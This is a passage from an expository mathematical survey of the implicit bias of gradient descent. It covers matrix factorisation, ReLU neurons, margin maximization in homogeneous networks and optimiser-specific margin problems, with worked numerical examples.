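Which of these happens depends on the determinant, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of the top left and bottom right entries minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant never changes sign under gradient flow, provided the factors start with matched sizes. Every exact solution has the determinant w·0 − 1·1 = −1, so if training starts with a positive determinant, it can approach zero loss but never reach an exact solution.

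When the top right and bottom left entries have reached 1 and the bottom right entry has fallen to 0.01, the training loss, half the sum of squared errors, is only 0.00005. The top left entry, w, must exceed 100 for the determinant to stay positive. When the bottom right entry falls to 0.001, w must exceed 1,000. As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the matrix goes to infinity while its effective rank approaches 1.

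Common random starts give a positive determinant half the time, however small the starting weights are, and the theorem does not cover the other half. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two factors that start from a multiple of the identity, though the loss also approached zero in their experiments with deeper products and random starts.

The original conjecture assumes that training converges to a finite matrix, so this example does not strictly contradict it. But the same conflict arises with finite solutions if the bottom right entry is 0.01 instead of 0. If training starts from a matrix with a positive determinant, it can fit the data only with w at least 100, which gives a nuclear norm above 100. Setting w = 0.01 would also fit the data, with a nuclear norm of 2.

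### Learning one component at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe the selected matrix by the order in which training builds it. The order is easiest to see when every entry is observed. Let the target be a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues μ_i, and let the product U·Uᵀ start at α times the identity. Under gradient flow, the eigenvectors of the product match those of the target, and each eigenvalue σ_i follows

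dσ_i/dt = 2σ_i · (μ_i − σ_i)

The growth is exponential while σ_i is small and stops when σ_i reaches μ_i. The solution is

σ_i(t) = α·μ_i / [α + (μ_i − α)·e^(−2μ_i t)]

For small α, the eigenvalue stays near zero and then rises sharply at about time log(1/α) / (2μ_i). With α = 10⁻⁶, the eigenvalues with targets 4, 2 and 1 rise at about times 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9.

| Target eigenvalue | At time 1 | At time 2.5 | At time 5 | At time 10 |
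|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003 | 3.97 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.000007 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The matrix is almost exactly rank one at time 2.5 and almost exactly rank two at time 5. A smaller initialisation makes each stage last longer.

The order of learning can affect the result when entries of the matrix are missing. Training may fit all the observed entries after one or two components have grown, and because the errors are then zero, nothing makes the remaining components grow. If the matrix is fully observed, the order cannot affect the result because there is only one zero-loss solution.

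For general measurements, Li and colleagues compare gradient flow to a procedure they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. The procedure starts at zero, adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and runs gradient descent over rank-one matrices until it reaches a stationary point. If that point is not a global optimum, it adds another tiny component in the steepest remaining direction and continues over rank-two matrices, repeating these steps with the rank increasing by one each time until it reaches a global optimum.

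They proved that gradient flow follows the first stage of this procedure as the starting size shrinks to zero, provided one direction is strictly steeper than all the others. For later stages, they also assumed that training approaches each intermediate stationary point from a suitable direction. They tested the whole path on 20 × 20 matrices of rank 3 with 30% of the entries observed, using 20 random starts for each starting size. Gradient descent stayed closer to the greedy path as the starting size decreased.

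This analysis let Li and colleagues refute the nuclear-norm conjecture in its original form. Their example is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix whose observed entries are 1 in row 1, column 3, and 100 in both row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3, together with their mirror images. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation converges to a rank-one matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002, but a rank-two matrix with a nuclear norm of 400 also fits the observed entries. The missing entry in row 2, column 4 is 10,000 in the first matrix and 1 in the second.

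The greedy procedure takes the best next step and never reconsiders it, so it may not find the lowest possible rank. In this account, the selected matrix is the one a simpler algorithm reaches, and we have to run that algorithm on the data to find the matrix.

### One ReLU neuron is enough to exclude every function of the weights

The examples so far rule out particular quantities, such as norms. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) rules out every function of the weights for a single neuron, max(0, w·x), trained by gradient flow from zero with squared error.

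They used three training inputs with three numbers each: (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ). The labels are 16, 18 and 0, and γ is a number we can vary. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for any s of zero or less, because the neuron is off on the third input. The smallest of these solutions has s = 0. Vardi and Shamir proved that training ends at the following values:

| γ | Final value of s |
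|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

The third example causes the difference even though the neuron is off for that input in every solution. Early in training, the second weight rises above zero, which turns the neuron on for the third input. Since the label there is 0, gradient flow lowers the third weight. Later the second weight falls, the neuron turns off for that input, and the third weight stays at its lowered value.

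Suppose training always selected the solution that minimises some function R of the weights. All four final weight vectors fit all four datasets, so R would have to take the same value at each. Rotating the data rotates the training path, and rescaling the labels rescales it. Vardi and Shamir combined these changes to prove that R must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero, so minimising R cannot determine which nonzero solution training selects.

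The theorem requires each input to have at least three components. It does not apply to activation functions that always increase, such as the leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope below zero. For those, gradient flow that reaches zero loss finds the solution nearest to the initial weights. The theorem also does not rule out that training minimises some function of both the weights and the data. A useless one always exists, such as the function that equals 0 at the weights training returns and 1 everywhere else, so the open question is whether a simple one exists.

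Vardi and Shamir reached a similar conclusion for a network that multiplies the neuron's output by a trained weight v. If training starts close to zero, the length of w ends up equal to v, and no function of the weights can describe any further bias in which solution training reaches. This result relies on an assumption about where training converges. They supported the assumption with simulations but did not prove it.

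Convexity does not restore the missing quantity. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, give a convex loss of two weights whose global optima are the points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0:

L(w) = ½ · min over a ≥ 0 of [p² + p·q + q²], where p = w1 − a and q = w2 − 1

The optimum nearest to the origin is (0, 1), but gradient flow from the origin moves diagonally at first and ends at about (0.19, 1). On the loss ½(w2 − 1)², gradient flow from the origin ends at (0, 1). Both points are optimal for both losses, so a function whose minimisation explained both runs would have to give them equal values. Using examples like this, Dauber and colleagues proved that no single function, apart from irregular ones, describes which solution stochastic gradient descent selects across all convex problems.

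### Estimating the preference from a training run

We can also try to measure implicit bias in networks that are too complicated for these proofs. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, treat the trained weights as if they minimised the training loss plus an unknown penalty R. At such a minimum the two slopes cancel:

∇R(θ) = −∇L(θ)

We can compute the right side for any trained network, then look for the penalty in a chosen family whose slope best matches it. If the family is λ times the sum of squared weights, there is one unknown, λ, and one equation per weight.

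The method recovered penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had added to deep ReLU networks, most accurately at moderate strengths. It also recovered the penalty that theory predicts for linear regression when training stops early. It was less successful with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. On MNIST, the best-fitting multiple of the sum of squares explained only a small part of the loss gradient. Networks retrained with this penalty instead of dropout did not match the original test performance.

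The method has a more basic limitation when applied to the choice among zero-loss solutions. In the earlier example with two weights and one training example, the loss gradient is zero at both (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8), so the method estimates λ = 0 at each. Rudoler and colleagues also propose comparing individual training steps with the loss gradient. But each step of plain gradient descent is exactly the step size times the negative gradient, so this comparison finds no difference either. Comparing the steps with gradient flow instead reveals only the difference due to finite steps. The method therefore measures departures from the loss gradient, while the preference for low rank in matrix factorisation appears even when training follows the gradient exactly.

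### Guarantees that do not need an exact quantity

An approximate description may be enough to prove something useful. For a single ReLU neuron, Vardi and Shamir showed that gradient flow never moves the weights further from any zero-loss solution. Let w* be the shortest such solution. If training starts at zero and reaches zero loss, the final weights are no further from w* than the origin is, so they are at most twice as long as w*. In the example with γ = 5, the final weights are less than 0.1% longer than w*. Statistical theory can turn a bound on the length of a neuron's weights into a bound on its error on new data.

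*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of the discrepancy for random inputs in high dimension. In the simplest case, each of the n inputs consists of d independent numbers with variance 1, and d is at least a large multiple of n². A single ReLU neuron cannot produce negative outputs, so its best output for an example with a negative label is zero. If n₋ of the labels are negative and the labels have similar sizes, the distance between the weights that gradient descent reaches and the shortest weights that fit equally well is of order √(n₋/d), with high probability.

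The proof also shows that the difference comes from the first step. After that step, training proceeds exactly like linear regression on the positively labelled examples alone, so it never corrects whatever the first step added along the other inputs. If all the labels are positive, gradient descent finds the shortest solution exactly.

Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close in high dimension. This is true of the absolute distance, but the shortest weights also shrink as d grows. High-dimensional random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the n₊ positive labels give the shortest solution a length of order √(n₊/d). If half the labels are negative, the distance between the two solutions remains a roughly constant fraction of that length, however large d becomes.

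A pair of neurons with opposite output signs behaves similarly, with each neuron fitting the labels of its own sign. Both results require small starting weights that turn every neuron on for every example. From a random start, a single neuron can stay off for a positively labelled example, and training then stops at a local optimum that is not global.

We can sometimes prove that a training method performs well on new data without describing the solution it selects. In the convex problems that Dauber and colleagues study, stochastic gradient descent uses each of T examples once and returns the average of the weights from all its steps. A standard theorem bounds the expected loss of these averaged weights on new data by the lowest achievable loss plus B·ρ/√T, where B limits the length of the weight vector and ρ limits the slope of the loss.

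Dauber and colleagues constructed a problem of this kind in which no penalty explains the good performance on its own, even one chosen to suit the source of the data. With probability at least one in ten, the solutions that match or beat the selected one on both training loss and penalty are so numerous and varied that, on some other convex problem, one of them could fit the training examples perfectly and still do badly on new data. This happens when the number of weights is at least comparable to the number of examples. The standard theorem still applies to their problem, but it requires a convex loss and fresh examples at every step, and neural network training usually satisfies neither condition.

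## Deep classifiers and the KKT points of the margin problem

Theorists have a more general result for classification than for regression. Gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the direction with the largest margin. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a weaker version for a large class of deep networks, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, completed it. In these networks, training approaches a KKT point of the margin problem, which may not be an optimum.

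### The theorem

The result concerns homogeneous networks. For some fixed power k, every c > 0 and every input x, they satisfy

f(cθ, x) = c^k · f(θ, x)

A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree k, where k is the number of layers. In a two-layer network, doubling every weight quadruples every output. The sign of the output stays the same, so the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights, θ/‖θ‖.

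Let the labels y_i be +1 and −1, and let q_i(θ) = y_i · f(θ, x_i), which is positive when the network classifies example i correctly. The margin is the smallest q_i divided by ‖θ‖^k. We use the exponential loss, added up over the examples instead of averaged:

L(θ) = exp(−q_1) + … + exp(−q_N)

Suppose that gradient flow brings this total below 1 at some moment. Every example is then on the correct side, because a single mistake would contribute at least 1. From then on, the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without bound, and their direction converges to the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem:

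minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to q_i(θ) ≥ 1 for every i

The same holds for the logistic loss, with log 2 (about 0.69) as the threshold. Lyu and Li show that finding the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints is equivalent to finding the direction with the largest margin. In a direction with margin γ, the smallest such weights have ½‖θ‖² = ½γ^(−2/k).

A KKT point satisfies the constraints and, for some numbers λ_i ≥ 0,

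θ = Σ λ_i · ∇q_i(θ), with every λ_i · (q_i(θ) − 1) = 0

At a KKT point, the weights are a sum of non-negative multiples of the gradients of the training examples' margins, where an example's margin is its label (1 or -1) times the network's output. Only examples with a margin of exactly 1 contribute. ReLU has no gradient at its kink, so weighted averages of nearby gradients replace it there, as in the definition of Clarke stationary points.

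Lyu and Li also describe the limit as the maximum-margin linear classifier for a fixed set of features, the gradients at the final weights, but other features might have allowed a larger margin. They acknowledge that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent misses the largest margin. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that the KKT point may not even be a local optimum.

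### A two-layer example

Take the network u·(w1·x1 + w2·x2) and one training example, the input (1, 2) with label +1. The first KKT condition becomes

u = λ(w1 + 2·w2), w1 = λu, w2 = 2λu

The only direction that satisfies it is (u, w1, w2) = (2.24, 1, 2), apart from the same direction with all signs reversed, which gives the same network function. This direction has a margin of 1.118, the largest possible.

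If gradient flow starts at (1, 1, 0), then 2·w1 − w2 stays at 2 and u² stays equal to w1² + w2². We can use these two facts to calculate the weights at any value of the loss.

| Training loss | Weights (u, w1, w2) | Margin | Output on the new input (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (the start) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 3 |
| 10⁻² | (1.58, 1.38, 0.77) | 0.92 | 4.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | (2.57, 1.88, 1.75) | 1.05 | 5.5 |
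| 10⁻¹² | (3.57, 2.35, 2.69) | 1.08 | 5.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | (10.2, 5.33, 8.66) | 1.114 | −13.5 |

The margin rises throughout training, as the theory predicts. The limiting classifier puts the point (3, −2) in the negative class, but the network puts it in the positive class until the loss falls below about 10⁻⁵⁰.

### Why the margin rises and the direction settles

The proof starts from the scaling property. Differentiating it with respect to c, at c = 1, gives θ·∇q_i = k·q_i. Gradient flow moves the weights along −∇L = Σ exp(−q_i)·∇q_i, so

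θ · dθ/dt = k · Σ exp(−q_i) · q_i

This quantity, r, is positive once every example is on the correct side, so the norm of the weights keeps growing. Each exp(−q_i) is at most the total loss L, so every q_i is at least log(1/L). Therefore r is at least k · L · log(1/L).

The margin itself can fall for short periods. Lyu and Li therefore follow a smoothed margin:

γ̃ = log(1/L) / ‖θ‖^k

The smoothed margin is never above the true margin, and it is below it by at most log N / ‖θ‖^k, which vanishes as the weights grow. Two effects change its logarithm. The falling loss raises it at a rate of at least k‖∇L‖²/r, and the growing weights lower it at the rate k·r/‖θ‖². Since r/‖θ‖ is the length of the part of the gradient that points along the weights, Pythagoras' theorem gives

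d/dt log γ̃ ≥ (k/r) · ‖g‖²

where g is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the weights. The smoothed margin therefore never decreases, and it increases whenever the weights turn.

The smoothed margin has an upper bound, so it converges. But the direction of the weights could still circle forever, turning more and more slowly. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow does this. Their theorem therefore covers only limit points, the directions that training keeps returning to ever more closely.

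Ji and Telgarsky closed this gap for definable networks. They proved that the direction traces a path of finite length, so it must converge. Definable functions cannot oscillate infinitely often, and they include everything built in finitely many steps from polynomials, exponentials and maxima, such as ReLU networks.

We still have to show that the limit is a KKT point. Because the total increase in log γ̃ is finite, g is very small compared with the whole gradient at arbitrarily late times. At these times −∇L is almost parallel to θ. Since −∇L is a sum of positive multiples of the ∇q_i, this gives the first KKT condition in the limit. The second condition follows as it does for linear classifiers, because the examples with the smallest margin come to dominate the sum.

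Ji and Telgarsky proved that the angle between θ and −∇L tends to zero if the network's gradients are continuous. This result does not cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump, but the KKT result still applies to them because it requires near-alignment only at a sequence of late times.

### Where practice departs from the assumptions

The theorem assumes that training has already fitted the data, meaning that the total loss is below a threshold. For 50,000 images and the logistic loss, this requires an average loss per image below 0.000014. In the CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, the average was still about twice that after 4,000 epochs, although the network had classified every training image correctly long before. The threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so the margin may start rising before the loss reaches it. Ji and Telgarsky suggest using other theory, such as the proofs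 for very wide networks, to show that training gets below the threshold.

The theorem also describes the limit of unlimited training. Lyu and Li proved that the length of the weights grows only like (log t)^(1/k), where t is training time. In a ten-layer network at a fixed margin, doubling that length multiplies log(1/L) by 1,024, so the loss L would have to fall from 0.001 to 10⁻³⁰⁷². Any part of the weights that has stopped changing, like 2·w1 − w2 in the example, therefore loses its influence extremely slowly in a deep network.

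Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. With a constant step size, the margin kept rising but reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. The loss in that run fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent.

Ji and Telgarsky also increased their step size as the loss fell, and trained image networks on CIFAR-10 until the loss was around 10⁻⁸ or lower. The margins of the individual training images levelled off, both in a version of AlexNet without biases and in a standard DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover. But on a small synthetic problem, the regions that their network assigned to each class kept changing well after it had classified every training example correctly.

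Weight decay prevents the weights from growing without bound, so training with it ends at a positive loss and the theorem no longer applies. Lyu and Li mention a related result by Wei and colleagues. As the weight penalty shrinks to zero, the global optimum of the penalised loss approaches the direction with the largest margin, but training need not find that optimum.

Many networks are also not homogeneous. A first-layer bias preserves homogeneity because it acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, but a bias in a later layer breaks the scaling rule. In a two-layer network, for example, doubling all the parameters doubles the output bias but quadruples the rest of the output. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also break the rule. Normalisation layers rescale the signals that pass through them, so making the earlier weights larger has little or no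 effect on the output.

### Finite, noisy steps and networks that are nearly homogeneous

Lyu and Li extended their theorem to gradient descent with finite steps, but only for smooth networks and gradients computed on all the data. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) removes both restrictions with a theorem that covers ReLU networks trained on random subsets of the data. Any constant step size works, because the gradients shrink so quickly as the weights grow that later steps hardly change the weights' direction.

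In return, Schechtman and Schreuder assume that the margin stays above some positive number for the rest of training. Under gradient flow, reaching a low enough loss once guarantees this, but a noisy step could lower the margin again. Their conclusion is also weaker, because the direction approaches the set of KKT points but may not converge to any one of them.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the scaling rule to allow departures that grow more slowly than the k-th power of the weights' length. The relaxed rule covers networks with biases in any layer, skip connections and smooth alternatives to ReLU, including residual networks without normalisation layers. It does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, both of which standard transformers have.

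The theorem also requires the loss to fall further, to a threshold that depends on how far the network can depart from the scaling rule at its current weights. Cai and colleagues prove that the direction of the weights then converges. Under an extra assumption that excludes the kinks of ReLU, they also prove that the limit is a KKT point. Both results extend to finite steps of any size if the network is smooth enough and the loss is already low enough for that step size.

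The margin problem in this theorem concerns a simplified network:

f_H(θ, x) = limit of f(rθ, x) / r^k as r grows

For example, in the network u·w·x + w·x, the second term comes from a skip connection. Multiplying the weights by 100 multiplies the first term by 10,000 but the second by only 100, so f_H is u·w·x. Biases after the first layer disappear in the same way. Vardi cites a similar earlier result that when a network is a sum of homogeneous parts with different powers, training may favour solutions that discard the part with the lowest power. However, at the weights that real training reaches, skip connections and biases can still contribute a large share of the output, so f_H may describe the trained network poorly.

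### A different optimiser gives a different margin problem

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to steepest descent in any norm, with infinitely small steps. The proof is similar, but the optimiser's norm replaces the Euclidean length in the smoothed margin and in the margin problem. Any limit point of the direction is again a KKT point.

Earlier theorems for deep networks mostly left out momentum. Gronich and Vardi (2026) included it in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They proved that Adam approaches a KKT point of the margin problem in which the size of the weights is measured by their largest absolute value, and that Muon approaches a KKT point of the version that uses the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the network.

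In the two-layer example, each of these margin problems has only one KKT direction, up to sign changes, so we can calculate the direction to which each optimiser converges.

| Optimiser | Size that its margin problem minimises | Limiting direction (u, w1, w2) | Class of the new input (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (2.24, 1, 2) | Negative |
| Sign descent, Adam | Largest absolute weight | (1, 1, 1) | Positive |
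| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights | (1, 0, 1) | Negative |
| Muon | Largest singular value of any layer | (2.24, 1, 2) | Negative |

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar result for mirror flow, with yet another function in place of the length of the weights.

Gronich and Vardi's theorem has stricter conditions than the one for gradient flow. The network has to be smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU but allows its square, max(0, z)². The learning rate has to shrink faster than t^(1/k − 1), but slowly enough that its sum is infinite. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the direction of the weights converges to a direction with a positive margin, which nobody has proved for Adam or Muon on these networks.

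This analysis of Adam leaves out the small constant in its divisor. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the constant's effect when training two-layer networks to distinguish two MNIST digits. With its default settings, Adam at first behaved like sign descent and raised the margin relative to the largest weight. Once the loss was below about 10⁻⁷, that margin began to fall, and the margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights slowly rose. Accuracy had stopped changing long before, so they conclude that sign descent better describes a typical run.

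Gronich and Vardi tested their predictions by training two-layer networks to separate even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin. Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest margins relative to the largest weight, and Muon reached the largest margin relative to its own norm. The pattern also held for ordinary ReLU networks, although these appeared to violate an extra condition that the proof needs in order to cover them.

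To check that the direction converges, they compared the weights during training with the final weights. The cosine of the angle between the two was above 0.99 throughout the second half of every run. But their learning rate was proportional to t^(−0.8), so a normalised optimiser travels only about 13% of its total distance in the second half, which left the direction little room to change whether or not it was converging.

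People often use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. Gronich and Vardi proved that the margin problem then depends on the ratio of the two learning rates. The problem minimises the size of the weights, defined as the larger of two numbers: the largest absolute value among Adam's weights, and the largest singular value among Muon's matrices times the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Raising Muon's learning rate tenfold therefore reduces the second number to a tenth for the same matrices, which can change which classifier training approaches.

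AdamW's weight decay keeps the weights bounded, so it leads to a different optimisation problem. Gronich and Vardi cite a proof by Xie and Li that, for smooth networks and losses, AdamW's limit points are KKT points of the problem of minimising the training loss under a cap on the largest absolute weight.

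## When the KKT point is not even a local optimum

Gradient flow on a homogeneous classifier approaches a KKT point of the margin problem, but the weights at that point can be much larger than necessary. Vardi and colleagues worked out which networks this happens in. Their main counterexample is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, trained on two examples.

### Two neurons and two examples

The network is

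f(x) = v1 · max(0, w1·x) + v2 · max(0, w2·x)

and the training inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose that neuron 1 starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight v1, while neuron 2 starts inactive on both.

An inactive ReLU has no gradient, so w2 and v2 never change, and neuron 1 has to fit both examples alone. The two inputs push the horizontal part of w1 in opposite directions. The input with the smaller output pushes harder, so the horizontal part never grows. The vertical part and v1 grow without limit, and the training loss tends to zero. If we scale the weights so that the output on each example is exactly 1, the limiting direction is

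w1 = (0, 2), v1 = 2, w2 = (0, 0), v2 = 0

Neuron 2 keeps its starting weights, but they become negligible compared with neuron 1's. The sum of squared weights is 4 + 4 = 8.

Giving each input its own neuron lowers the sum of squared weights. Both inputs have length √17/4, or about 1.03. If w1 points along (1, ¼) and is as long as v1, an output of 1 requires v1² = 4/√17, so the neuron's squared weights sum to about 1.94. Two such neurons bring the total to 16/√17, about 3.88, and no wider network of this kind can achieve a smaller total. In a two-layer network, the largest margin in a given direction is 1 divided by this total, so training reaches a margin of 0.125 when 0.258 is possible.

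The two solutions also give different outputs on new inputs. On (1, −0.1), the limit of training outputs 0, which assigns the input to neither class, while the smallest network outputs 0.92.

### An arbitrarily small improvement

So far this shows only that the KKT point is not a global optimum. To show that it is not a local one either, Vardi and colleagues change the weights slightly. For any ε between 0 and ½, take

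w1 = (ε/2, 2 − 2ε), v1 = 2, w2 = (−√(2ε), 0), v2 = √(2ε)

Neuron 1 still gives 1 on the input (1, ¼), but only 1 − 2ε on (−1, ¼). Neuron 2 is now active on (−1, ¼) and adds the missing 2ε. Both examples keep an output of 1, and the sum of squares becomes

8 − 4ε + 17ε²/4

which is less than 8. With ε = 0.01 it is 7.96. Since ε can be as small as we like, better solutions lie arbitrarily close to the KKT point.

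The KKT test misses the better points nearby because it uses only slopes. The output of neuron 2 is a product of two weights that are both zero at the KKT point. Moving each weight by √(2ε) changes the output by at most about 2ε, so the slope there is zero. The sum of squared weights also increases by an amount of order ε, so we have to compare the two changes directly.

Each example has a KKT multiplier of λ = 2 here, so lowering the output that neuron 1 must supply on one example by a small amount δ reduces half the sum of squares by about 2δ. A new neuron pointing at that example can supply δ while adding only 0.97δ to that quantity. For two inputs of equal length and the same label, adding such a neuron lowers the sum of squares whenever the angle between the inputs exceeds 120 degrees. Here the angle is 152 degrees.

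### How often training starts this way

If w1 points in a random direction, the chance that it is active on both inputs is 7.8%, because the directions that activate it on both span 28 of the 360 degrees. The chance that w2 is inactive on both is also 7.8%. Half of all starts have a positive v1, so all three conditions hold in about 0.3% of starts, or 0.6% if we also count starts with the neurons swapped.

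Vardi and colleagues describe this as a constant probability under standard initialisation schemes, meaning a fixed positive number, which can be as small as 0.3%. The actual share of starts that end at this KKT point may be higher, because their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, training can switch off a neuron that has a negative output weight and starts active on one input.

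The result still holds if the inputs change slightly. Vardi and colleagues also point out that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large if the inputs point in nearly opposite directions. Replacing ¼ in both inputs with a smaller height h gives the following values.

| Height h | Sum of squares that training reaches | Smallest possible sum | Share of starts that meet the conditions, in either order |
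|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 3.88 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 3.98 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 4.00 | 0.001% |

In this family, the largest shortfalls come from the least likely initializations, and adding neurons makes these initializations even less likely. With ten randomly oriented neurons and h = 0.25, the probability that each neuron starts out active on either both inputs or neither is less than one in 100 million.

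Changing the optimiser does not remove the problem, because an inactive neuron has zero gradient and sign descent does not update it either. From the same start, sign descent with very small steps approaches a solution whose largest weight is 2, although 0.89 would be enough. The theorems of Gronich and Vardi for Adam and Muon do not rule out the problem either.

### A neuron with zero weights in a linear network

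The problem does not require ReLUs. In a diagonal linear network with the output

a1·b1·x1 + a2·b2·x2

take the single input (1, 2) with label +1, and start with a1 = b1 = 1 and a2 = b2 = 0. The gradient for a2 is proportional to b2 and the gradient for b2 is proportional to a2, so both stay at zero. Training approaches the direction a1 = b1 = 1, with a sum of squares of 2. But we can also choose

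a1 = b1 = √(1 − ε), a2 = b2 = √(ε/2)

The output is then (1 − ε) + 2·(ε/2) = 1, and the sum of squares is 2 − ε. Increasing ε from 0 to 1 leads to the global optimum, which uses only the second input number and has a sum of squares of 1.

Unlike the ReLU example, this one works only if a2 and b2 start at exactly zero. If they start at a small positive value δ instead, they grow and eventually overtake a1 and b1, because the second input number is larger, and the limit is the global optimum. But this takes a long time. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the second input number contributes half of the output only when the output reaches 1/δ². The loss at that point is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for δ = 0.1 and about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ for δ = 0.01. At any loss that practical training reaches, the network still looks like the suboptimal KKT point.

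### Which networks have a guarantee

Vardi and colleagues proved that the limit of gradient flow is an optimum of the margin problem for some types of network and found counterexamples for others. In the table, "global" and "local" mean that, if training gets below the loss threshold, the limit is always at least that kind of optimum. "No" means that they found a case where it is not even a local optimum.

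| Network | Condition at the limit | Linear units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | None | Global | No |
| Two layers, no shared weights | None | No | No |
| Two layers, no shared weights | Every hidden neuron has non-zero incoming weights | Global | No |
| Two layers, no shared weights | No hidden neuron receives exactly zero input on any example | Global | Local |
| Two layers, shared weights | No hidden neuron receives exactly zero input on any example | No | No |
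| Diagonal, three or more layers | No hidden neuron receives exactly zero input on any example | No | No |

For fully connected linear networks, the proof relies on how the layers align. In the limit, all the weight matrices have the same norm, and each produces output in only one direction, which is the direction the next layer responds to. The product of these matrices is the maximum-margin linear classifier, and no weights with a smaller norm can produce it.

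For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, we can replace each neuron's weights with the single vector v·w, as in the convex programs for penalised training. Minimising the sum of these vectors' lengths is a convex problem with linear constraints. If none of the vectors is zero, the KKT conditions of the original problem also hold for the convex one, where they guarantee a global optimum. The argument fails if a vector is zero, because length is not differentiable there, which is why it does not rule out the diagonal example.

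In ReLU networks, a KKT point may not be a local optimum even if all the weights are non-zero. Vardi and colleagues give an example with four neurons and the inputs (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all labelled +1. Each neuron starts out pointing at a different input, and by symmetry they all keep their directions during training. In the limit, every input weight vector w has length 1 and every output weight v is 1, so the sum of squares is 8. Turning and shortening the neurons slightly, so that (0, 1) becomes (ε, 1 − ε) and the others change in the same way, reduces this sum to 8 − 8ε + 8ε², or 7.28 when ε = 0.1. The network's output on each input is still 1, because the input gets 1 − ε from its own neuron and ε from a neighbour.

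The KKT conditions, which test slopes, miss the improvement here even though it is proportional to the size of the change. This happens because each neuron's switching point lies exactly on two of the inputs. At such a kink, the KKT conditions for ReLU networks accept any average of the slopes on the two sides, including the zero slope of the inactive side, and this hides the neighbour's contribution.

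If no neuron receives exactly zero input on any example, a small enough change to the weights cannot switch a neuron on or off. The network then behaves near the limit like a linear one, and the convex argument shows that the KKT point is a local optimum. This guarantee does not cover networks in which training leaves a neuron inactive on every example. Such a neuron has zero gradients, so its weights at a KKT point must be zero, which makes its input zero too.

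With shared weights, the limit can fail to be a local optimum even when every neuron receives non-zero input. For example, consider a small convolutional network that applies the same two weights to the patches (4, 0.71) and (−4, 0.71) of a single input. From a symmetric start, the shared weights keep pointing along (0, 1) because the large first coordinates, 4 and −4, cancel. Tilting the shared weights slightly towards the first patch, while raising that patch's output weight and lowering the other, would fit the example with smaller weights overall.

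The counterexample with three layers has a different cause. In a diagonal network, each input number passes through one weight per layer. If the product of these weights is p, the smallest possible sum of their squares is 2p with two layers, but 3·p^(2/3) with three. If the input is (1, 1) and every weight starts at 1, the limit divides the output equally between the two input numbers, with p = ½ for each, and the squared weights sum to 3.78. Products of 0.75 and 0.25 lower this sum to 3.67, and putting everything on one input number lowers it to 3. With two layers, all of these divisions would give the same sum. Training reaches this limit only from a perfectly balanced start, because with three layers the larger product outgrows the smaller one.

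### Optimality one layer at a time

Vardi and colleagues also consider a weaker goal. They hold every layer except one at its limiting value and ask whether the remaining layer has the smallest weights that still give every example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

In a linear network of any depth, even one with shared weights, each layer at a KKT point is globally optimal when the other layers are held fixed. The output is then linear in that layer's weights, so the layer's problem is convex and the KKT conditions guarantee a global optimum. Any improvement to the whole network therefore has to change at least two layers together. In the diagonal example, a2 and b2 are both zero, so changing only one of them has no effect.

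ReLU networks don't always have this property. In the example with four neurons, the improvement changes only the first layer. A KKT point is a local optimum for a given layer if no neuron in that layer or any later one receives exactly zero input.

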